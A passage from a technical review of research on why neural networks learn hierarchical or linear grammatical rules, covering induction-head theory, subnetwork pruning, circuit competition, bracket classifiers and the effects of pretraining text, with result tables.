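In the syntax experiments, the effect of diversity is an empirical finding. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a similar effect for a simpler task. Each training sequence consists of ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another ℓ irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The network has to predict the output token. With ℓ = 3, the sequence has the form

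x x x t o x x x t,

and the answer is "o". One way to find it is to look for the earlier occurrence of "t" and copy the token after it. An attention mechanism that does this is called an induction head. But the two gaps always have the same length in training, so the answer is also always the middle token. A network can get every training sequence right by associating position 9 with position 5, position 11 with position 6, and so on. This positional shortcut fails when the gaps have different lengths.

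Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ. The theorem uses what Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where the maximum and the sum run over all gap lengths in the training data. If every gap has length 3, R is 1. If gaps of 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. In general, R falls as the lengths become more varied.

Let N be the number of tokens that can serve as the trigger. Kawata and colleagues proved that R has two thresholds, both of order 1/N. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network answers correctly for every combination of gap lengths that fits within the maximum sequence length, and if R is above the upper one, it fails on some of them. They proved this for unlimited training data and showed that it also holds, with high probability, for a large enough finite sample.

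The reason is that training strengthens the two mechanisms differently. A sequence with gap length ℓ has 2ℓ + 3 tokens before the answer. It strengthens only one positional association, the one from position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2, by an amount proportional to 1/(2ℓ + 3). The strongest positional association therefore has a strength of about

max q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3).

The induction head uses the same operation at every gap length, so all the sequences contribute to it. But each sequence contains only one of the N triggers, which leaves a strength for each trigger of about

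(1/N) Σ q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3).

Since 2ℓ + 3 grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, comparing these strengths amounts to comparing R with 1/N. More varied gaps split the positional signal among many associations without splitting the induction signal. Adding triggers does split the induction signal.

R also depends on which gap lengths are used. If the lengths are equally common and start at 1, the number of different lengths needed to bring R down to about 1/N grows exponentially with N, but if they start at about N, roughly N different lengths are enough. Longer sequences therefore make the model more likely to learn the induction head, but they take more compute to process. The distribution that brings R down to 1/N with the least compute uses gap lengths from 1 to N, each with a frequency proportional to its length.

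The proof applies to a much simplified transformer that has one layer. Its input at each position already includes the previous token, and training consists of one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on the task. Accuracy on unequal gaps again rose with the variety of gap lengths, though the transition was less sharp.

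The theorem is closer to the choice between memorizing and learning a rule than to that between the linear and hierarchical rules. The positional shortcut consists of a separate association for each length, much as a network trained on little syntactic variety learns how to treat individual structures. "Front the first auxiliary" is a single rule that works for every ambiguous question, so more variety among those questions would not weaken it in the same way. This fits Qin and colleagues' results, in which diversity made networks more likely to settle on a rule and the kind of sentence determined which rule.

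Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a comparable effect of diversity with standard training. Their transformers saw one example of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary tokens, then two new tokens to complete in the same pattern. In some training sets, each token appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could succeed by memorizing each token's role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, networks trained on these sets failed when the roles were reversed. With larger vocabularies they passed, presumably because there were more roles to memorize. Networks without attention gave similar results, and Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. That conclusion may not extend to syntax, where adding stacks or tree-shaped computation changed the learned rule with the same data.

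Depth also made little difference in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), where each task corresponds to a direction in space. Transformers began to handle directions outside their training range once that range was wide enough, and the range had to be about equally wide at every depth tested.

### Meaning and images

Children also learn from what sentences mean and from what they see. Yedetore and Kim tested the effect of meaning by also training the network on pairs that match a statement with its logical formula, which the network has to produce. For "the newt does sleep", the formula is Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)), where ιx.Newt(x) stands for "the newt". These pairs included center-embedded statements, but the question pairs remained ambiguous.

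The first experiment used Petty and Frank's type of network, with early stopping. Over ten runs, the average share of hierarchical answers rose from 5% without the formulas to 60% with them. When networks were trained on next-word prediction for 300,000 steps, those given the formulas reached the hierarchical rule much sooner and varied less between seeds. Sequence-to-sequence networks did not reach the hierarchical rule from words alone, but with the formulas they mostly stayed above 75% after the first 10,000 steps.

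The formulas may help because they resemble the correct questions. The formula for "the newts who do fly don't see the yak" begins with the negation from "don't", just as the question begins with "don't". To test this, Yedetore and Kim replaced negation with tense and moved the symbol for the main clause's tense to the end of the formula, but the formulas still helped. Copying formulas without translating any sentences did not help, so exposure to hierarchical notation is not enough.

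In simpler tasks, putting parentheses around the main auxiliary made networks trained to predict the next word learn the hierarchical rule quickly and consistently, while putting them around the main verb gave no benefit over words alone. Translating sentences into formulas probably helps because a network has to identify the main auxiliary to write them. This would also explain why networks trained with formulas still learned the hierarchical rule after Yedetore and Kim removed agreement. The formulas are far more explicit than anything a child receives, and Yedetore and Kim treat them as an upper bound on what a child could infer about meaning.

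Images are closer to the evidence children have. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) trained networks to write image captions, almost all of them ambiguous about which noun the verb agrees with. A picture could reveal the subject. The picture for "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" shows two things playing, although the noun nearest the verb is singular. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks with random noise in place of the images.

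Images helped early in training when they were simple computer-generated pictures. One model, trained with 1% disambiguating captions, scored 91 with images and 33 without after 100 steps, on a scale where 50 is chance. After 500 steps, both versions scored close to 100. Real photographs made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps on a dataset of about 350,000 photographs and captions, the same model scored about 82 with images and 83 without. Nine other pretrained image encoders also gave little or no lasting benefit on photographs. On both kinds of data, networks first followed the linear rule when disambiguating captions were rare or absent.

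Real captions often don't accurately describe what is in the picture. One photograph of a single boy was captioned "Boys with eyes like that drive me crazy", so a network that chose the verb form by counting the boys in the image would get it wrong. Kuribayashi and Baldwin suggest that learners may need prior knowledge, or cues such as pointing and gaze, to connect the words to the right part of a scene.

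## Competing rules inside one network

When a network's generalization accuracy rises from near 0% to 100%, it may have replaced the linear rule with the hierarchical one. Or it may contain a mechanism for each rule and gradually change how much each contributes to its answers. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they have looked inside trained networks, switching off parts of them and recording where their attention goes.

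### Searching for subnetworks

Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules in transformers they had trained to predict the next word in ambiguous questions. Each network has 48 attention heads (separate attention mechanisms that work in parallel), with eight in each of its six layers. They pruned heads to find a subset that follows a given rule on its own.

They froze the trained weights and multiplied the output of every head by a new number, its gate. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes its output. They then trained only the 48 gates, to minimize

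(prediction loss on the first word of the question) + 0.015 × (number of open gates).

The second term is a sparsity penalty on the number of open gates, which favors closing any gate that does little to improve the predictions. This number has no useful gradient, since moving a gate from 0.6 to 0.5 doesn't change it. The procedure therefore treats each gate as random and adjusts the probability that it is closed. After 10,000 steps, every gate is fully open or fully closed.

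The subnetwork that results depends on the examples used to train the gates. Ahuja and colleagues tried three choices, shown here for a network 15,000 steps into its training:

| Network | What the gates were trained to do | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | no pruning | 30% |
| Pruned on training data | get ambiguous questions right | 23% |
| Pruned on withheld questions | get 100 of the withheld questions right | 100% |
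| Pruned on both | get ambiguous questions right and 100 withheld questions wrong | 0% |

Pruning on the training data removed about 80% of the heads without harming in-distribution performance, and the remaining subnetwork behaved much like the full network. The other two searches found subnetworks in the same weights that behaved very differently. One always fronted the main auxiliary, which the full network did in only 30% of cases. The other never fronted it but still answered all the in-distribution questions correctly.

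A score of 0% does not quite prove that the last subnetwork follows the linear rule, because the search rewarded any wrong first word. The tense task tests this more directly. Ahuja and colleagues trained the gates on sentences whose main verb agreed with the most recent noun, as the linear rule requires, and again found a subnetwork that matched the rule.

### When the rules appear and disappear

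Ahuja and colleagues repeated the search on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They could find a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still got almost all the withheld questions wrong. The search for the linear subnetwork occasionally failed during the first third of training. After that, both subnetworks remained detectable to the end, even though the full network's behavior moved toward the hierarchical rule. Structural grokking in these networks therefore looks like a slow change in the balance between two mechanisms that both formed early.

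Pruning might create the rules it finds. There are 2⁴⁸ ways to set 48 gates, or about 280 trillion, and some of them might produce almost any pattern of answers. As a control, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and all three searches failed. This is fairly weak evidence against the possibility, because an untrained network has no skill at the task for a subset of its heads to preserve.

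Networks trained on data that fit only one rule provide a better control. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 original ones. The full network learned that rule within a few thousand steps, but they found no linear subnetwork in it. Across 128 combinations of search settings, no subnetwork scored below about 25%, the score expected from choosing at random among the four auxiliaries. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and also answered familiar questions correctly. Pruning therefore can't extract both rules from every competent network, and both seem to form only when the training data fit both.

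*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on circuit discovery, reports that searches for circuits can return structurally different ones that do the same job. Even when pruning finds a subnetwork, it may be one of many that would work equally well.

Networks with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results, but with one head per layer, neither search succeeded on average over five seeds. The full one-head networks still averaged about 70% on the withheld questions, compared with 60% for the four-head networks. Ahuja and colleagues leave this case unexplained. Switching off whole heads may be too coarse a method here, because a six-layer network with one head per layer has only 64 possible subnetworks. If both rules depend on the same heads, switching heads off cannot separate them.

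### Separate circuits or shared parts

Ahuja and colleagues' pruning results show only that the two subnetworks coexist, although the paper describes them as competing. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested the competition account in *The Heuristic Core* by further training BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A shortcut, answering yes if the sentences share many words, works on most examples but fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". As in structural grokking, accuracy on such pairs rose long after ordinary accuracy had leveled off.

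Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that were in every subnetwork, including the smallest ones, which relied entirely on the shortcut. This is evidence against competition between separate circuits, which should leave few heads shared between the subnetworks that use the shortcut and those that avoid it. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences. Removing these heads from the full model did not stop it from using the shortcut, and accuracy on the difficult pairs fell sharply. The smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on those pairs also grew as the model generalized, whereas earlier work on grokking had predicted that it would shrink as a small general circuit replaced a large memorizing one.

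BERT seems to build its better method on top of the shortcut. The same could be true of question formation, where the linear subnetwork forms about 3,000 steps before the hierarchical one. For example, both rules require finding auxiliaries, and the same heads could do that for both. But BERT had learned a lot of English before this training, so it may not be a good guide to a small network that starts from random weights.

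### Competition as a race

Experiments on a simpler task give direct evidence that circuits compete while they form. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain is a table giving the probability of each next symbol after the current one. The network can memorize the K tables and work out which one produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new tables. With few tables, the network went on to memorize them, and with more than about 94, it learned to estimate. Near that threshold, 64 training runs with different random seeds split into two groups. In one group the network learned to estimate early, and in the other it still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

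Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a simple model in which two circuits, a and b, share control of the output:

p = θpₐ + (1 − θ)p_b,

where pₐ and p_b are the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next symbol and θ is the weight on circuit a. Training raises θ whenever pₐ is larger than p_b. It also improves circuit a at a rate proportional to θ and circuit b at a rate proportional to 1 − θ. A circuit with a small early lead gets more control, so it learns faster while the other slows down. It can win this way even if the other circuit would eventually have made better predictions.

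If the network adopts whichever circuit it learns faster, changing either circuit's learning speed should move the threshold. Gibson and colleagues slowed the estimating circuit by shrinking some of its gradients, without changing what the network could compute. The network then needed about twice as many tables before it learned to estimate. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the table in use, it needed about ten times as many. However, between the first threshold and a second one at roughly 7,000 tables, networks that had learned to estimate later switched to memorizing because it gave a lower training loss.

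Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how much one circuit can hold back another. Their sequences consist of token pairs, such as "ab gh cd", followed by a single token, such as "g", whose partner the network has to predict. An induction head finds the earlier "g" and copies the token after it. For common tokens, which usually have the same partner, the network can instead memorize the pair. Let r be the share of sequences that end in a rare token, which the network cannot memorize, and let v be the share of common tokens whose partner differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual pairs, the average gradient that builds the induction head is approximately

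(r + (1 − r)v) × (the gradient without memorization).

The factor in front is the share of sequences on which memorization fails. If r and v are both 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so memorization removes about four fifths of the gradient. If both are zero, both methods fit every sequence and the gradient is almost zero. The proof applies to a simplified transformer with only attention layers.

The ambiguous question pairs resemble this last case, because a network that confidently fronts the first auxiliary gets almost no gradient toward the hierarchical rule from a question's first word. That may help explain why the hierarchical rule takes over so slowly.

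### What the initial weights decide

If a small early advantage can determine which of several competing solutions a network learns, the initial weights should matter. Musat and colleagues tested this in three-layer transformers with one head per layer. An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers, one to attend to the previous token and a later one to find the match. It could therefore form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All final tokens were rare, so memorization could not help.

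They trained several thousand of these networks, varying the initial strength of two components and starting the others at zero. One of the two does the matching in layer 2, and the other does it in layer 3 using layer 2's output. They trained only the seven components that make up the three circuits. To identify the dominant circuit, they kept one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

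The initial weights determined which circuit won, and in parts of the range a tiny change could switch the winner. But strong initial components did not by themselves make a circuit win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need the components in both layers 2 and 3 to start strong, although it uses only the one in layer 2. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong start for the layer 3 component helps the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which in turn holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

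All three circuits implement the same rule, so this experiment shows that initialization determines where the network builds a mechanism, but not that it affects how the network generalizes. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing bracket classifiers that differed only in their initial weights or only in the order of their training data. The two kinds of difference had similar effects on how the networks treated unfamiliar strings, and either could change accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Nobody has yet shown how to predict from a network's initial weights which rule it will learn.

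### A leftover rule in bracket classifiers

The linear subnetworks in the pruning experiments could still answer every training question correctly. Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers suggest that a network may also retain a rule that doesn't fit its training data. In the string "())(", the running count of opening parentheses minus closing ones is 1, 0, −1, 0. The counting rule accepts the string because the count ends at zero, while the nesting rule rejects it because the third position is a violation, meaning that the count there is negative.

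The 270 classifiers cover three depths, two numbers of heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay, with 15 runs of each combination. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On strings where the rules disagree, depth made a large difference:

| Layers | Networks | Always followed the counting rule | Followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
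| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The number of heads had no detectable effect. Weight decay generally made networks of the same depth behave more alike.

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 applied the first-symbol heuristic only to unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues propose that the heuristic is left over from early training, when it worked better than guessing. The networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but nothing in training required them to suppress it on unfamiliar ones.

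Two observations support this. Weight decay tends to remove mechanisms that no longer reduce the loss, and every one-layer network trained with it followed the counting rule. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting first went through a period when they scored about 55% on the unfamiliar strings, which is what the heuristic would score. At the checkpoints Li and colleagues saved, networks in this period were almost always judging by the first symbol. Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, an obsolete mechanism can determine how a network handles new inputs without affecting its results on any test of familiar ones.

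### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

Li and colleagues then tested whether a network's processing of familiar strings reveals which rule it will use on unfamiliar ones. A bracket classifier produces its answer at a marker after the last symbol, so they measured each head's attention from that marker to each symbol. In their terms, a head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other symbols. They call it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of symbol. Such a head has no obvious use in a network that only counts.

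They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, the prediction held for 96% of those with a hierarchical head. However, only 68% of the networks that favored nesting had such a head. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting while attending equally to every symbol, so a network can follow the rule without a hierarchical head.

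For question formation, Li and colleagues used 79 six-layer transformers that differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, attends to the main auxiliary. A head qualified if it gave that word more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favored the hierarchical rule, and these networks made up 85% of all those that favored it. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favored the rule, so predicting it for every network would have been right 67% of the time. The head helps predict which rule a network favors, but much less than in the bracket task.

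Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above one from outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Information used for the prediction | Random held-out networks | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
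| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings gave the best predictions when the method had data from other networks with the same settings, but they were almost useless for a new combination of settings. Attention patterns were still somewhat informative for new combinations. The general statistics, which measure things like a head's largest attention weight but not nesting, did about as well as the hierarchical heads. In question formation, the general statistics scored 0.72 and the main-auxiliary head scored 0.76.

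These methods still depend on knowing the possible rules. Li and colleagues chose which heads to look for with the nesting and hierarchical rules in mind, and fitted the statistical predictor to networks whose behavior on unfamiliar strings they had already measured. Someone who knows the possible rules could usually write test items that distinguish between them instead. Examining a network's internals is most useful when such items are hard to obtain.

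A later method avoids naming the rules, but it indicates only which classifiers are likely to be robust, not which rule any of them learned. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measure how similar an image classifier's circuit for each class stays across kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and subtract the similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

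### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether heads that predict the nesting rule also help carry it out. They forced every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier symbols. The result depended on which of two types of hierarchical head the network had. Violation-detecting heads attend more to violations in every string. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last symbol is a violation, and to the other symbols if it isn't.

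Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. But ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow that rule less often and networks with sign-matching heads follow it more often. The results were similar when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

One possible reason is that the counts in the test strings are always equal, so the last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to symbols that obey the nesting rule rather than to the evidence that the string breaks it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The heads are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic, because weight decay made them more common.

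This reversal applies to heads classified by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as in the main prediction test, ablation tended to reduce use of the nesting rule for both types. The evidence that a predictive head can oppose its rule is therefore sound, but it applies to only some of the heads used to make the predictions.

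In question formation, ablating the main-auxiliary heads changed average accuracy on the withheld questions by less than one percentage point. These heads are somewhat predictive of the hierarchical rule, but the networks don't seem to need the heads' attention patterns to apply it.

An ablation's effect on familiar inputs can also be a poor predictor of its effect on unfamiliar ones. Making attention uniform lowered the bracket classifiers' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often substantially changed their answers on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but fail elsewhere. A component that seems unnecessary in ordinary tests may therefore still help determine which rule the network follows on new inputs.

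## What pretraining adds

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so the researchers knew every sentence the networks had learned from. Practical language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Researchers can then train them further on a specific task, which is called fine-tuning. If a pretrained model fronts the main auxiliary after fine-tuning on ambiguous questions, the pretraining text may have determined that choice, since the fine-tuning data did not.

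The pretraining text may include direct evidence, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and certainly includes indirect evidence, such as center-embedded statements. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) counts whatever a model learned in pretraining as part of its inductive bias on the later task. This fits the usual definition if "the data" means only the fine-tuning set. If it also includes the pretraining text, the model's preference for one rule may be a response to evidence, in which case it reveals little about the architecture. A similar ambiguity arises when an agent keeps a goal from an earlier stage of training.

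### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformers on ambiguous questions and passives. T5 and BART had learned from English text by restoring removed parts. Their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, had also learned from German. The fine-tuning sets followed McCoy and colleagues' design, including the copying pairs. For comparison, they also trained one-layer LSTMs and transformers from scratch on the same examples. The scores below are for the withheld sentence types and count only whether the model chose the right auxiliary or noun to move.

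| Network | English questions | German questions | English passive | German passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The networks trained from scratch nearly always followed the linear rule when they got an item wrong. mBART's 59% is an average over fine-tuning, and its best score was above 90%.

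The pretrained networks were also much larger, with 12 layers instead of one. To separate size from pretraining, Mueller, Frank and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the large networks on the same examples for up to 500 epochs. The best of them scored 50% on English questions, so their architecture alone did not lead them to the hierarchical rule. They did not settle on the linear rule either, and the researchers suspect that 100,000 examples are too few for networks of that size. The control also used sequence-to-sequence training, so it does not show what a large network would learn from scratch by next-word prediction. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, sequence-to-sequence training rarely produced the hierarchical rule for questions.

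The researchers also looked for direct evidence in mT5's pretraining text. In a sample of 118.3 million English sentences, they searched for statements next to the matching question, with at least two different auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fit both rules. They then estimated the frequency of disambiguating pairs by multiplying the frequency of these pairs by that of sentences with an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject:

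(13 / 118.3 million) × (526,944 / 118.3 million) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

mT5 saw roughly 3.8 billion English sentences in pretraining, so it would have met about two disambiguating pairs. The estimate assumes that the two frequencies are independent.

This search leaves out questions that appear without a matching statement. "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" is direct evidence on its own, because the relative clause still has its auxiliary and the main clause has lost one. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues flagged about 25,000 sentences in a 100-million-word corpus (0.22%) as possible questions of this kind. Their filter was deliberately broad, so the true number is lower, but probably still far higher than the number of matching pairs. So the 2022 experiments are good evidence that pretraining creates a preference for the hierarchical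 rule, but they don't show that it can do so without direct evidence.

### Which text and which network

Mueller and Linzen next asked what in pretraining produces this preference. They began with public versions of T5 that differed in shape but had all learned from about 34 billion words of web text. Larger networks tended to do better on the withheld questions, but the rank correlation between parameter count and whole-sentence accuracy was only 0.51. Adding parameters as extra layers raised accuracy much more than adding them by widening the layers. A wide network with four layers each in its encoder and decoder had more parameters than a narrow one with 12 layers in each, but it did no better on questions and did worse on passives.

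To compare kinds of text, they pretrained their own networks on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, these networks chose the correct auxiliary in the following shares of withheld questions:

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

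Speech to children also did better at every width Mueller and Linzen tried. To get more than half of the withheld questions right, networks needed about 100 million words of web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each network once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so small differences may be accidental, but the advantage of speech to children is large and consistent.

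They suggest two reasons for the benefit. Speech to children uses fewer different words, so each word recurs in more contexts, and its short sentences often have an obvious structure. Their experiments do not separate the two. The benefit disappeared when they mixed the 5 million words into a larger corpus. Adding them to 100 million words of web text changed accuracy from 67% to 60%, and adding them to 100 million words of Wikipedia changed it from 27% to 20%. Neither change was significant. Speech to children therefore seems to help only when it makes up most of the training text.

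### Why another experiment on child-directed speech failed

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yedetore and colleagues, whose networks learned from slightly more text of the same kind and still favored word order. In the six-way ranking test, the networks ranked only one option first less often than the fully correct question. On most of the 24 other grammatical contrasts in a standard test, most of the networks scored above 90%, so they had not failed to learn grammar in general.

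Yedetore and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Mueller and Linzen's, in which networks learned to form questions rather than rank finished ones. They trained networks to predict the next word in speech to children, then to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real questions from the same kind of speech. On new pairs from this source, the networks almost always got the first word of the question right. On artificial sentences where the two rules give different questions, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Compared with training on the question pairs alone, pretraining made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

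The amount of text cannot explain the conflict between the two studies, since Mueller and Linzen used less than Yedetore and colleagues. Depth may be part of the explanation, because Yedetore and colleagues' transformers had only four layers. The pretraining objectives also differed, but Yedetore and colleagues used next-word prediction, which had favored the hierarchical rule in networks trained from scratch.

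The fine-tuning data seem a more likely cause. Mueller and Linzen's set was about nine times as large and included copying pairs with center-embedded statements, and such pairs can strongly affect which rule a network learns. They cannot be enough by themselves, since the small networks that Mueller, Frank and colleagues trained from scratch on the same kind of data followed the linear rule. But pretraining may make it easier for a network to use the evidence in these pairs.

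Real questions also use more auxiliaries than the artificial ones, and Yedetore and colleagues found that the networks' behavior depended on the particular words. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually fronted the first one. For others, they usually fronted the same word regardless of its position, or began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. A network can fit ordinary questions using rules about individual words, without learning either general rule.

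### Removing direct evidence from the corpus

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested the role of direct evidence by removing it before training. They covered four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar, with a total of 4,500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
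| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot move out of) | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? |
| Binding (what "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

A network gets a pair right if it predicts the grammatical sentence better, so guessing gives 50%. The training corpora had 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words, a range that covers estimates of how much language children hear by age five. The three smaller corpora were about three quarters transcribed speech, and each had two versions, one without direct evidence about questions and binding and one with such evidence at its natural rate. The researchers had identified no direct evidence to remove for the other two phenomena.

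These are the transformers' average scores over three seeds. GPT-2, an older model with the same architecture as the larger of these transformers, learned from 40 gigabytes of text.

| Training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M words, direct evidence removed | 55.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| 10M words, direct evidence kept | 55.0% | 67.9% | 53.4% | 64.9% |
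| 50M words, direct evidence removed | 53.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
| 50M words, direct evidence kept | 54.1% | 76.2% | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| 100M words, direct evidence kept | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-2 | 78.7% | 95.1% | 77.5% | 43.6% |

Removing direct evidence made almost no difference to scores on questions and no consistent difference to scores on binding. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalize from indirect evidence alone, since every score in the first row is significantly above chance. This is convincing for islands, but 55.7% on questions shows at most a slight preference, and that preference did not grow with more text. With 100 million words, the transformers chose the right question 58% of the time when the relative clause was like "who did read the book", and no more than 50% of the time when it was like "who the boy did see". Children do improve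 with age on such questions, from 38% accuracy in the younger group to 80% in the older one, in figures that Yang and colleagues take from Crain and Nakayama. However, the children had to produce the questions, which is harder than choosing between two.

The type of text also had a different effect in Yang and colleagues' experiments than in Mueller and Linzen's. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on questions than those trained on speech-heavy text at every corpus size, scoring 60.4% against 51.9% at 100 million words. (The paper's text says the speech-heavy corpora did better on questions, but its scores show the opposite.) The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues tested networks straight after pretraining, while Mueller and Linzen first trained theirs on 100,000 examples of a task and then tested how they extended it. A network might barely distinguish grammatical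 questions from ungrammatical ones and still tend to use phrase structure when it learns to form them.

Direct evidence probably had little effect because there was so little of it. In Yang and colleagues' corpora, direct evidence about questions made up at most about 0.2% of the sentences. By contrast, in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), replacing 1% of a web corpus with artificial sentences targeting one grammatical contrast raised accuracy on that contrast from 20.9% to 69.4%. The contrast is about where "only" must stand to allow a word like "ever", as in "Only the boys who Ann knows have ever sung" but not "The boys who only Ann knows have ever sung". Untargeted artificial sentences lowered accuracy to 17.0%, so the gain did not come from artificial text in general. On three other contrasts, targeted sentences raised scores by 13 to 28 points.

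Yang and colleagues also tried giving the transformer additional biases, using the 10-million-word corpus without direct evidence:

- They first trained it on strings of nested brackets, to accustom it to hierarchical patterns.
- They used parses of the training sentences to make its attention follow grammatical relations.
- They made it concentrate on nearby words at first, as a child with limited memory might. In epoch t, a word d positions back lost d × 0.6ᵗ from its attention score, so the penalty had almost vanished by the tenth and last epoch.

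Using parses gave the best results on three broad tests of grammar, followed by focusing on nearby words. On the four phenomena, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and none of these biases improved results on all four. Parses helped with questions and binding but not with islands, which improved when bracket training was combined with the focus on nearby words. The improvement on questions is consistent with Nandi and colleagues' earlier success with parses.

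Models trained on far more text can make these distinctions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which sentence in each pair was grammatical, it was right more than 90% of the time on every type. Its training text is not public, so we cannot tell from this result whether the model relied on direct evidence.

### Evidence in one language, test in another

In the two-stage experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, evidence in the first corpus slightly improved agreement in English. Each version of that corpus had 50 million tokens. In the version with evidence, half the text consisted of sentences with both an embedded clause and a noun between subject and verb. The other version, like the English corpus that followed, had no sentences with either.

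The table gives the gain on CLAMS, in percentage points, from having the evidence in the first corpus. CLAMS is a set of artificial sentence pairs that test whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject or with a closer noun. The columns differ in how many tokens (words or parts of words) had the same vocabulary entry in both stages.

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | None shared |
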